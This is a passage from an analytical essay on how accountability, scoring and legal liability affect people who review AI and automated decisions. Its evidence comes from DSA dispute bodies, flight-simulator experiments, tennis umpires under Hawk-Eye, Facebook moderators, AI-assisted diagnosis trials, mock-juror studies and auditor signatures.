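Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases (59%) in which it reviewed the content from April 2025 to March 2026. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a figure of 84.4% for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives combined figures for several dispute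 bodies, as well as figures for the platforms' own appeals.

| Who reconsidered the decision | Period | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves, after users appealed | The Act's first two years | 30% of 165 million decisions |
| Dispute bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% of 2,907 decisions |
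| User Rights | 2025 | 84.4% of concluded proceedings |

Users choose which decisions to challenge, and they are more likely to challenge those that seem wrong, so none of these figures is the error rate of a platform's moderation. The flags of the reviewer in the invented example have the same bias. Her colleague reverses the AI on 46 of her 125 flags, or 37%, although only 5% of all the AI's outputs were wrong. Of his 46 reversals, 19 are mistakes.

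The mix of cases also affects the disagreement rate. Almost half of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed (1,433) concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these cases and 48% of the others. More than 1,000 of its reviewed cases came from just three civil society organisations, which were looking for harmful posts that platforms had missed. Different complainants in another year could change the overall rate even if the quality of moderation stayed the same.

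Missing evidence distorts the figures further. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, the Appeals Centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times. Counting those decisions as reversals would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. User Rights' figure of 84.4% is high partly because of similar decisions. Of the disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on missing information, nearly always for the user. In cases where it conducted a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

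The figures also don't separate a filter's mistakes from a human moderator's. They show that when cases reach an outside reviewer, the reviewer often disagrees with the platform, but they don't show how many of an AI's errors the reviewer catches.

How much a dispute body can change the outcome depends heavily on the platform. User Rights has the same formal authority over TikTok and Meta, but far more authority over TikTok in practice. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

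Some platforms reconsider their decisions as soon as they learn of a dispute. According to Eder and colleagues, 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases ended this way, without a ruling, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A flag can work by making the original decision-maker look again. It tends to work slowly when the case goes to a ruling, which took the Appeals Centre 65 days on average.

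Many of the Appeals Centre's rulings change nothing. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the cases from the three civil society organisations, but knew of only "a handful" that the platforms had carried out. If a hospital likewise carried out only 13% of the corrections that the invented reviewer's colleague ordered, the two reviewers' combined work would reduce errors by about one per 1,000 outputs instead of eight.

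## Reviewers who know their decisions will be checked

A radiologist who expects a colleague to ask about her readings has a reason to check the AI's output carefully, even if nobody could sue her. The hospital can create this kind of accountability just by telling her that someone will ask. It could improve her d′ by making her look harder, or it could only move her threshold towards whichever answer is easier to defend.

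### Who asks, when and about what

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability. They concluded that accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before they decided and didn't know what their audience thought, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). In a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said that for accountability to help, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

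The views of the person checking a decision matter because adopting them takes less effort than working out an answer. If a radiologist knows that her head of department trusts the software, agreeing with it is the safe choice, and asking her to explain her decisions could increase her automation bias. If she knows that he distrusts the software, she may override it too often. If she doesn't know what he thinks, her best preparation is to look for the objections that anyone might raise.

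Reviewers usually know the views of the people they answer to. Wilkins makes this point about people at work in general, who usually answer to managers or voters. The bail judges, for example, could easily guess what voters would punish. They followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, with little change in misconduct.

Telling reviewers in advance that their decisions will be checked can change what they look at. A radiologist who knows before she opens a scan that a colleague will ask about it can compare it with last year's scan or order another view. If the colleague asks without warning a week later, she can only defend the reading she gave. Making reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's output could create a similar problem, because it gives them an earlier answer to defend.

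*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes accountability for how someone reached a decision from accountability for how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when the people they answer to care about the process. Later research suggests that the better kind depends on the task.

Judging reviewers by outcomes works badly when the AI is usually right. If 5% of its outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves 20 of them unread has about a 36% chance of approving no errors. Over 1,000 outputs, she would be right 95% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the invented reviewer, who left 115 errors. A manager who looked only at results would prefer the reviewer who doesn't check. He would learn more by asking both what they looked at, although a reviewer who expects that question might spend her time on notes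 that make her look thorough.

### Accountability in flight simulators

In 2000 Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that participants in a computer flight simulation had to justify their strategies and their results. Accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance. Because participants answered for both, the experiment can't show whether accountability for strategies or for results mattered.

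The researchers also compared accountability for different aspects of performance. People showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites this result when discussing how to reduce automation bias.

People often do several jobs at once, so the effect of holding them accountable depends on which job they have to answer for. In the version of the simulation that Skitka describes for NASA, students read gauges and followed a map while using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and the joystick task took most of their attention. A student who expected questions only about that task would have had a good reason to neglect the gauges. A bank that asks its reviewers to explain only their slowest cases might likewise get faster decisions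 and less checking.

Accountability probably did more than remind people to check, because reminders had little effect in another of Skitka's experiments. In that experiment, 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs, and the monitoring aid gave six wrong instructions. Students told they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones, while those told they *must* followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Only training that explained omission and commission errors helped. It lowered the average to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors.

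Accountability may matter most when the AI is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

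We would expect this if accountable students checked for themselves instead of copying the aid. But if the experimenters divided the students evenly between the four combinations of aid and accountability, each group had only 13 people, so they could easily have missed a real difference between two groups. Also, few hospitals would buy software that was wrong 40% of the time, and a reviewer has much less to gain from checking an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

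An authority figure was present in these earlier experiments, so Wilkins tested whether accountability would work without one. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half heard that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in how well they and the automated partner scored. However, hearing that nobody was collecting data may have led the second group to make less effort than usual, which could explain the difference.

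### Pilots who felt accountable

Experimenters also tested professional pilots in a simulator with the computerised displays of a modern cockpit. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on errors. When the experimenters reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

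Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report a similar pattern in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In two groups of people in a simulated cockpit, those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias.

A careful pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments without one causing the other, so airlines might not increase checking by making pilots feel accountable. Suppose half of the pilots are careful and check 80% of the automation's messages, while the rest check 40%. If 75% of the careful pilots and 25% of the others say they feel accountable, the pilots who say so will check 70% of messages on average, and those who don't will check 50%. The gap of 20 percentage points appears even though feeling accountable changed nobody's behaviour.

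Comparing the assigned groups is the better test because assigning accountability at random avoids this problem. That comparison showed no clear benefit. The comparison based on feelings is also weaker because the experimenters made it after the main result had come out, and researchers who divide the same data in enough ways will usually find some difference.

The assigned accountability may have failed because it added little. Airline pilots already answer to their employers and are responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter's questions may not have seemed important. Instructions also may not reliably change how accountable people feel. In Wilkins's study, participants who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly more prepared to justify their decisions than those who expected none. If the same is true of reviewers, a hospital that announces a monthly meeting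 can't assume its staff will feel more answerable.

Another result from the pilots casts doubt on reviewers' explanations of their decisions. When the pilots described how they had decided, they tended to remember seeing signals that they had expected but that had not been there. Similarly, a radiologist might sincerely say that she compared two images when she looked at only one. A log of the images she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

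### Tennis umpires and public correction

Professional tennis shows how people respond to being checked in a job they care about, and there is an unusually good record of their mistakes. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge the umpires' calls with Hawk-Eye, which uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed. A large screen shows the result to the whole stadium, and if the umpires were wrong, Hawk-Eye's ruling replaces their call. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the umpires were right. They rarely run out, so almost any call could lead to a public correction.

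Hawk-Eye checks the umpires' calls, so the roles of person and machine are the reverse of those in AI review, but the umpires face the same kind of pressure as a reviewer who knows that someone may examine her decisions. Hawk-Eye also recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls, so researchers can count the umpires' errors with and without review.

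Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's singles tennis matches without challenges and 589 with them. For balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, they estimate that the umpires' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower in matches with challenges. The standard error was 0.8 points, so this could be chance. The evidence that umpires became more accurate is therefore weak, but knowing that a machine would correct them doesn't seem to have made them careless.

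The types of error changed more clearly. Umpires had wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and this share rose by 8.6 percentage points. The share of balls up to 20 mm inside the line that they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points. In signal detection terms, the umpires lowered their threshold for calling a ball in.

Almog and colleagues think this happened because some corrections cause more trouble than others. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, Hawk-Eye's correction settles who won the point. If he wrongly calls it out, he stops play, and the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball before awarding the point or replaying it. The players can dispute that judgment. The umpires seem to avoid the mistake that would be more unpleasant for them, like the judge who avoids releasing a defendant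 against a recommendation.

| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | Initial calls with review | Left after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball in, called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

These figures are not adjusted for differences between the matches. They show that most of the improvement came from Hawk-Eye's corrections, since the umpires' own errors fell by only about 1.4 per 100 calls. Challenges corrected about a third of the mistaken "in" calls and a fifth of the mistaken "out" calls.

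Whether the umpires' new habits helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If mistaken "in" and "out" calls are equally harmful, the new habits made the technology more valuable, enough to justify spending about 32% more on it than if the umpires had not changed. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, the new habits made the technology less valuable. Reviewers who know that their boss worries most about missed cancers might likewise raise more false alarms, which could be good or bad for patients.

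Umpires may have improved most when they had time to be careful. Their error rate on shots other than serves fell by an estimated 2.3 percentage points from 13.6%, though the evidence for this is modest. Serves average about 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots, and the overall error rate on them did not change. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. A reviewer with ten minutes to read a loan application has far more opportunity to turn extra effort into accuracy than an umpire watching a serve.

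Umpires also reacted to individual corrections, calling more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction to a mistaken "out" call was 8.9 percentage points stronger for each additional correction. Some of this may be useful learning, if an umpire discovers that he has been misjudging balls from where he stands. But he can learn little from one bad call about where the next ball will land, so he may also be overreacting, as the less skilled bail judges did after hearing about a violent crime by another judge's defendant.

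Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, so other differences between them could explain part of these results. The change in errors just outside the line exceeded the change just inside it by 14.5 percentage points. When Almog and colleagues included only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, this gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Television had shown Hawk-Eye replays before players could use them, so the umpires' mistakes were already partly public. A leading tennis official told the researchers that umpires had no instructions to call more balls in, which makes it less likely that such instructions caused the change.

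*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a similar system that Major League Baseball introduced for balls and strikes in 2026. The umpire makes the first call, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for a review. The result is final and public. According to Almog and colleagues, early research on this system found that umpires briefly adjusted their close calls after a correction, and that their thresholds shifted when most of the pressure from challenges came from one side.

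### Content moderators and their scores

A content moderator's score usually depends on another person's judgment, unlike Hawk-Eye's measurement of where a ball landed. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix. These employees decided whether reported posts broke Facebook's rules. Their decisions took effect, but Facebook's contractors had to meet an "accuracy" target of 95%, and moderators who scored below it risked losing their jobs.

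Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for another Cognizant employee to check. Facebook staff then checked some of that employee's decisions. A decision counted as accurate if the moderator and the people checking her work agreed. If she rightly removed a post but chose a different reason from theirs, the decision counted as an error, even though the user saw the same result.

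Such a small sample makes the score unreliable. If the score is based on 55 decisions, a third disagreement with the auditors takes a moderator below 95%. A moderator who agrees with them 95% of the time in the long run would still fall short in about half of all weeks by chance.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem that agreement differs from accuracy. Suppose a moderator is right about 95% of posts, an auditor is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each post needs a yes-or-no answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

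0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

The moderator misses the target even though she is more accurate than the auditor. A colleague who learned to predict the auditor perfectly would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the company would count the decision as correct.

The score therefore gives a moderator a reason to hide her own opinion. Suppose she is 70% sure that a post breaks the rules, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the auditor would leave it up. Leaving it up is then more likely to protect her score, even though she thinks removing it is probably right. Tetlock's warning about audiences with known views applies strongly here, because with each correction she learns more about what the auditors want.

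Some conformity is useful. Users can reasonably complain if one moderator removes a joke and another leaves an identical one up, and a platform can't be consistent if its moderators ignore rules they dislike. One moderator Newton interviewed carefully applied rules that often made no sense to him, and Facebook would probably consider that good work. Conformity becomes dangerous when moderators follow an auditor's mistakes instead of the rules.

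The interviews show more clearly that scoring changed how moderators spent their effort. Moderators had good reason to appeal whenever an auditor marked them wrong, which they called "getting the point back". Two former auditors said that moderators regularly lobbied them to change decisions, although the company prohibited it. One said that moderators had threatened him in the car park and that he began bringing a gun to work. NYU Stern (2024) also reports that disputes with quality-control staff took up moderators' time and attention. This left them less time to review new posts.

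Scoring may also discourage people from getting help with hard cases. A moderator in Phoenix could ask a more experienced colleague, but this took time, and managers asked him to explain himself if his daily count of reviewed posts fell into the 200s. Moderators said managers discouraged them from sending difficult questions to Facebook.

These accounts come from people willing to speak to a reporter, and a Facebook spokeswoman said the accounts did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. They also don't measure how often moderators gave an answer they believed was wrong. To find out, a company could randomly assign some moderators to private feedback and others to scores that affect their jobs, then compare the two groups' decisions on posts where independent experts had already agreed on the right answer.

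People may change how they work to please an evaluator even when they have no target to meet. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog and colleagues report an experiment in which workers used AI less and performed worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Radiologists could also use AI less and perform worse if their hospital reviewed how often they accepted the AI's readings and they thought frequent agreement made them look lazy.

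Scoring the two kinds of mistake separately would make changes in a reviewer's threshold easier to see. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association in the field, treats wrongful removals, failures to remove, and choosing the wrong action as separate errors. A single agreement score combines all three, so it might not change even if a moderator started removing every doubtful post.

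Companies can also try to estimate reviewers' accuracy without assuming the auditor is always right. Facebook (2020) describes CLARA, a statistical system that estimates the true answer for each post and how often each reviewer gets each kind of post right. In principle, disagreeing with a poor auditor need not lower a moderator's estimated accuracy. But the system still has to infer the true answers from data that include the reviewers' own decisions, so if nearly all of them misread the same slang term, it could count the few who understood it as wrong.

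## Reviewers who carry blame or legal liability

A content moderator with a low score can lose her job, but a radiologist who misses a bleed can also face a lawsuit. Like other kinds of accountability, liability could make her check the AI's work more carefully or push her towards the decision that is easiest to defend. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical cases or from work that doesn't involve AI.

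### Telling doctors that they are responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors in China to four groups. They dropped nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the doctor made a first diagnosis, then saw one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasons for it. If the two differed, the doctor could change the first diagnosis.

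The groups got different messages about responsibility. The table summarizes each message and gives the share of final diagnoses that were correct and the gap between doctors' confidence and their accuracy. A doctor who was 80% confident on average but right 60% of the time would have a gap of 0.20.

| Group | Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
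| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final decision, whether or not AI is involved | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Cues at disagreement | When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor should check the information and take responsibility for the final decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9 percentage points worse than the control group to 9.8 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. Doctors read the message before making their first diagnosis, and first diagnoses were about equally accurate in every group, so responsibility doesn't seem to have made doctors study the cases more carefully.

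Equal sharing lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, though the effect was not quite statistically significant (P = .07). The effect on confidence was much clearer. These doctors got about half of the cases wrong, so a gap of 0.383 between their confidence and their accuracy probably means they were nearly 90% confident on average.

The cues at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (P = .004), or just over one more correct answer in every ten cases. The tiny confidence gap in this group is harder to believe. With only ten cases each, even doctors who judged their confidence well would typically show a gap of around ten points between confidence and accuracy by chance, unless they could tell almost perfectly which of their answers were right. The reported gap may be so small because Liu and Wu let overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

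The patients were invented, so nobody could sue these doctors over them. The whole session, including a questionnaire, took about ten minutes, according to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), a clinical trial registry page. That is less than a minute per case. Liu and Wu argue that their results contradict the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the doctor in charge responsible for what goes wrong. But reading a sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for facing a lawsuit, so the trial can't show how doctors would respond to a real one.

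The cues may also have worked by prompting doctors to think again. Doctors who got them agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the control group. If GPT-5.2 was usually right when it disagreed with a doctor, telling doctors "please check your answer" might have helped just as much. More revision can't be the whole explanation, because doctors in the equal-sharing group revised about as often and did worse. According to the trial's protocol, which ISRCTN published under the same title as the article, the doctors who got cues also saw how confident the AI was, which could have helped them decide which advice to accept.

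Separating these explanations would require another group that was reminded to check but not told about responsibility, and the AI's confidence would have to be shown to every group or to none. The results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a false override rate. A doctor who made the same mistake as the AI moved straight to the next case, so a message about disagreement could not have helped her.

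In a note on Liu and Wu's article, an editor also advises caution because they registered the trial with ISRCTN only after it had ended. They had, however, filed their plans on another site before collecting data.

### What mock jurors punish

Researchers estimate what liability a reviewer can expect by describing a case to members of the public and asking for a verdict. Real malpractice cases are less useful because most settle out of court and the rest take years.

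Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 mock jurors one of several versions of two invented lawsuits. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one lawsuit and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The versions differed in whether he had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

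In a second experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) gave 282 mock jurors a version of the brain bleed case in which the AI had correctly marked the scan as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient was given a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had interpreted it both before and after seeing the result.

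| Experiment | What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
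| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors blamed him much more when the AI had caught the bleed. This matches some bail judges' fear that an ignored warning makes a bad outcome look worse. Jurors blamed him less when they knew that the AI made mistakes too. Bernstein thinks that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect" and that seeing error rates corrects this impression.

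Reading the scan twice returned the radiologist's risk to about what it was without AI. Carey suggests in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors saw the single reading as passive deference to the AI, but that can't be quite right, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may have taken the first of the two readings as proof that he had formed his own opinion, but the experiment didn't test why they were more lenient when he read the scan twice.

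It also didn't test whether reading twice helps patients. The researchers expect it to reduce automation bias but take more time. If they are wrong about the bias, a hospital could adopt double reading and win more lawsuits without finding any more bleeds. Virtual Radiologic, an American company that reads scans for hospitals, instead runs its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's result differs from the report, a second radiologist decides whether to send the case back. Carey reports that the company chose this order to avoid biasing the first reading.

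### Following the AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who chose a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and a higher rating meant less blame.

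Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject unusual advice from AI, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia and colleagues found little sign that rejecting such advice would protect doctors. Participants gave the best ratings to doctors who accepted standard advice and the worst to those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, doctors who accepted it got slightly better ratings than those who rejected it and gave the standard dose.

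Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German participants because German courts do not use juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The German doctors in the study took the role of such an expert.

| The doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
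|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, which must mean 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

Every group was harder on a doctor who rejected standard advice than on one who accepted it, but the difference among Americans shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become less impressed by AI in the three years between the surveys. The second survey also worded its question slightly differently, which could explain some of the change. In the second survey, the difference in ratings between doctors who accepted unusual advice and those who rejected it was too small to matter much.

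### From verdicts to reviewers' decisions

All these participants judged a doctor after something had gone wrong. A reviewer has to decide beforehand, and her legal risk depends on the chance of harm and the chance of losing a lawsuit if harm occurs.

Suppose a doctor who harms a patient would lose the lawsuit 30% of the time if she had followed the AI and 60% of the time if she had rejected its advice. Suppose also that the wrong choice does equal harm either way. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, rejecting its advice lowers her legal risk only when:

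0.6(1 − p) < 0.3p

This is true when p is above 67%, whereas the best threshold for the patient is 50%. Like a bail judge who expects blame for contradicting an algorithm, she may follow advice she thinks is probably wrong. But if she is 90% sure it is wrong, following it is riskier for her as well as for the patient. Tobia and colleagues also argue that a high enough chance of harm should outweigh the protection that comes from following advice.

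The mock-juror experiments don't show whether doctors actually behave like this. Doctors may not know what jurors think, and they may rarely think about lawsuits while reading a scan. Carey reports an estimate that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. A rare event can still worry people, especially if it could damage their careers.

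Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain bleed experiments, thinks the fear of liability already affects decisions. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He argues that this fear leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. His experiments studied jurors, so his claim about radiologists is expert opinion.

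### Defensive medicine when patients can sue

A doctor practises defensive medicine when she makes a choice to protect herself from malpractice claims rather than to improve the patient's health. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes positive defensive medicine, which means ordering extra tests or procedures, from negative defensive medicine, which means refusing to perform risky ones. A radiologist who orders a second scan whenever the AI marks a bleed, even when she is sure the mark is wrong, is practising positive defensive medicine.

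To measure how much defensive medicine doctors practise, researchers need similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found them in the US Military Health System, a $50 billion-a-year programme for service members and their dependents (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*). Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependents can, as can anyone treated in a civilian hospital.

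When the military closed the hospital on a base, patients there became more likely to use civilian hospitals. Service members who switched to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, while dependents already had it. Comparing how treatment changed for the two groups helps separate the effect of liability from the effect of changing hospitals.

Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

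This is better evidence about liability than any of the experiments, because the lawsuits were real and the doctors were treating real patients. It suggests that doctors who could face a lawsuit provide more care, but patients gain little from it. In signal detection terms, the doctors' threshold for ordering a test probably fell. More testing could also have improved their ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, but a large improvement should have made patients healthier.

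The effect was also modest. Removing liability altogether changed spending by only a twentieth, which is a reason to doubt that liability transforms how carefully people check AI. AI could make the effect larger, since a warning from the software leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can show to a jury. Inpatient spending also covers surgery, nursing and much else that has little to do with reading scans, so the effect on diagnosis alone could be larger or smaller.

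### Sharing liability with the AI's maker

If an AI contributes to a mistake, a court could make its maker pay part of the damages. This gives the maker a reason to improve the AI, but gives the reviewer less reason to check it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models both effects.

In their model, an AI predicts which of two situations a user faces, and the user then spends effort working out whether a risky action is worthwhile. For example, an AI might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the doctor investigates whether intensive treatment would help this patient if he has it. If the AI predicts cancer, she treats him unless she learns that the treatment wouldn't help. If the AI predicts no cancer, she never treats him.

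The AI is right with probability q. If it wrongly predicts cancer and the doctor treats the patient, the treatment does harm worth c. Let v be the chance that treatment would help a patient who has cancer. Effort e is the chance that the doctor finds out whether it would. Her effort prevents harm when the AI's prediction of cancer is wrong and she discovers that the treatment would have been useless anyway, so the best effort for society satisfies:

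(1 − q)(1 − v)c = g′(e)

The right side is the cost to her of a little more effort. But the doctor pays only a share α of the damages, and may think that the AI is more accurate than it is. If she believes its accuracy is r, she chooses:

α(1 − r)(1 − v)c = g′(e)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, v is 0.5, c is 10, and effort e costs e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. The best effort is then 0.5, which a doctor with full liability chooses if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. If she believes the AI is right 95% of the time, she chooses 0.25. If she also pays only half of the damages, she chooses 0.125.

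Obidzinski and Oytana show that the doctor should be fully liable if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. The AI's maker then has the right incentive too, even though nobody can sue it, because a doctor who expects to pay for every mistake will pay more for a better AI.

This stops working when the doctor overestimates the AI. The maker's earnings depend on how accurate she believes the AI is, and her estimate may rise faster or slower than its real accuracy. If her estimate rises faster, she pays too much for each improvement and the maker spends too much on accuracy. Sharing the liability with the maker then reduces this overspending, and the less accurate AI can lead the doctor to work harder. In the example, if her share of the damages fell to 80% but she came to believe the AI was right only 90% of the time, her effort would rise from 0.25 to 0.4.

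If the accuracy a doctor imagines rises more slowly than the AI's real accuracy, she won't pay enough for improvements, and the maker will spend too little on them. This seems the more likely problem with an AI that is already good, because nobody can believe it is right more than 100% of the time. A doctor who thinks a 90% accurate AI is 95% accurate can raise her estimate by only five points, while the AI can still improve by ten. On average, each point of real improvement will raise her estimate by only half a point.

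Liability gives the maker a direct reason to close this gap, but it also gives the maker a reason not to, because a more accurate AI makes the doctor less careful. She then prevents less of the remaining harm, and the maker now has to pay for part of that harm. Liability could therefore raise or lower accuracy overall. Sharing it is worthwhile only if its combined effect on accuracy and effort outweighs the doctor's weaker incentive to check.

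The model assumes that the person who is liable also buys the AI. In a hospital, managers usually choose the software, so a radiologist's fear of lawsuits may have little effect on its price. The case for holding the AI's maker liable is probably stronger there than in the model, unless the hospital pays the radiologist's damages and considers that expense when choosing software. The model is also of little use for studying missed diseases, because in it the doctor can't override a prediction that the patient is healthy.

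Liu and Wu's results for the equal-sharing group fit the prediction that people work less when someone else shares the responsibility. But those doctors had no damages to share, and GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed the same throughout, so the trial tests at most half of the argument.

### Auditors who have to give their names

An employer or regulator can make blame more personal without changing who pays damages. Auditors check accounts that a company has prepared, much as a reviewer checks an AI's output. Audit reports traditionally carried only the firm's name, but Britain began to require the engagement partner, who leads the audit, to sign the report personally.

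*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after this change, and British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries. The results generally suggested that audits had improved. For example, companies' accounts contained fewer unusual adjustments to earnings, which can be a sign of manipulation. Audit fees also rose significantly, perhaps because auditors did more work or wanted compensation for the added personal risk.

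A model by Carcello and Santore (2015) predicts that an audit partner whose name is public will gather more evidence, making audit reports more accurate. But she will also report more conservatively than her firm would like, because she bears more of the embarrassment if she approves bad accounts. A reviewer who behaved like this would have a higher d′ and a lower threshold. The model also predicts that requiring partners to be named will probably leave them and their firms worse off, and won't necessarily benefit society.

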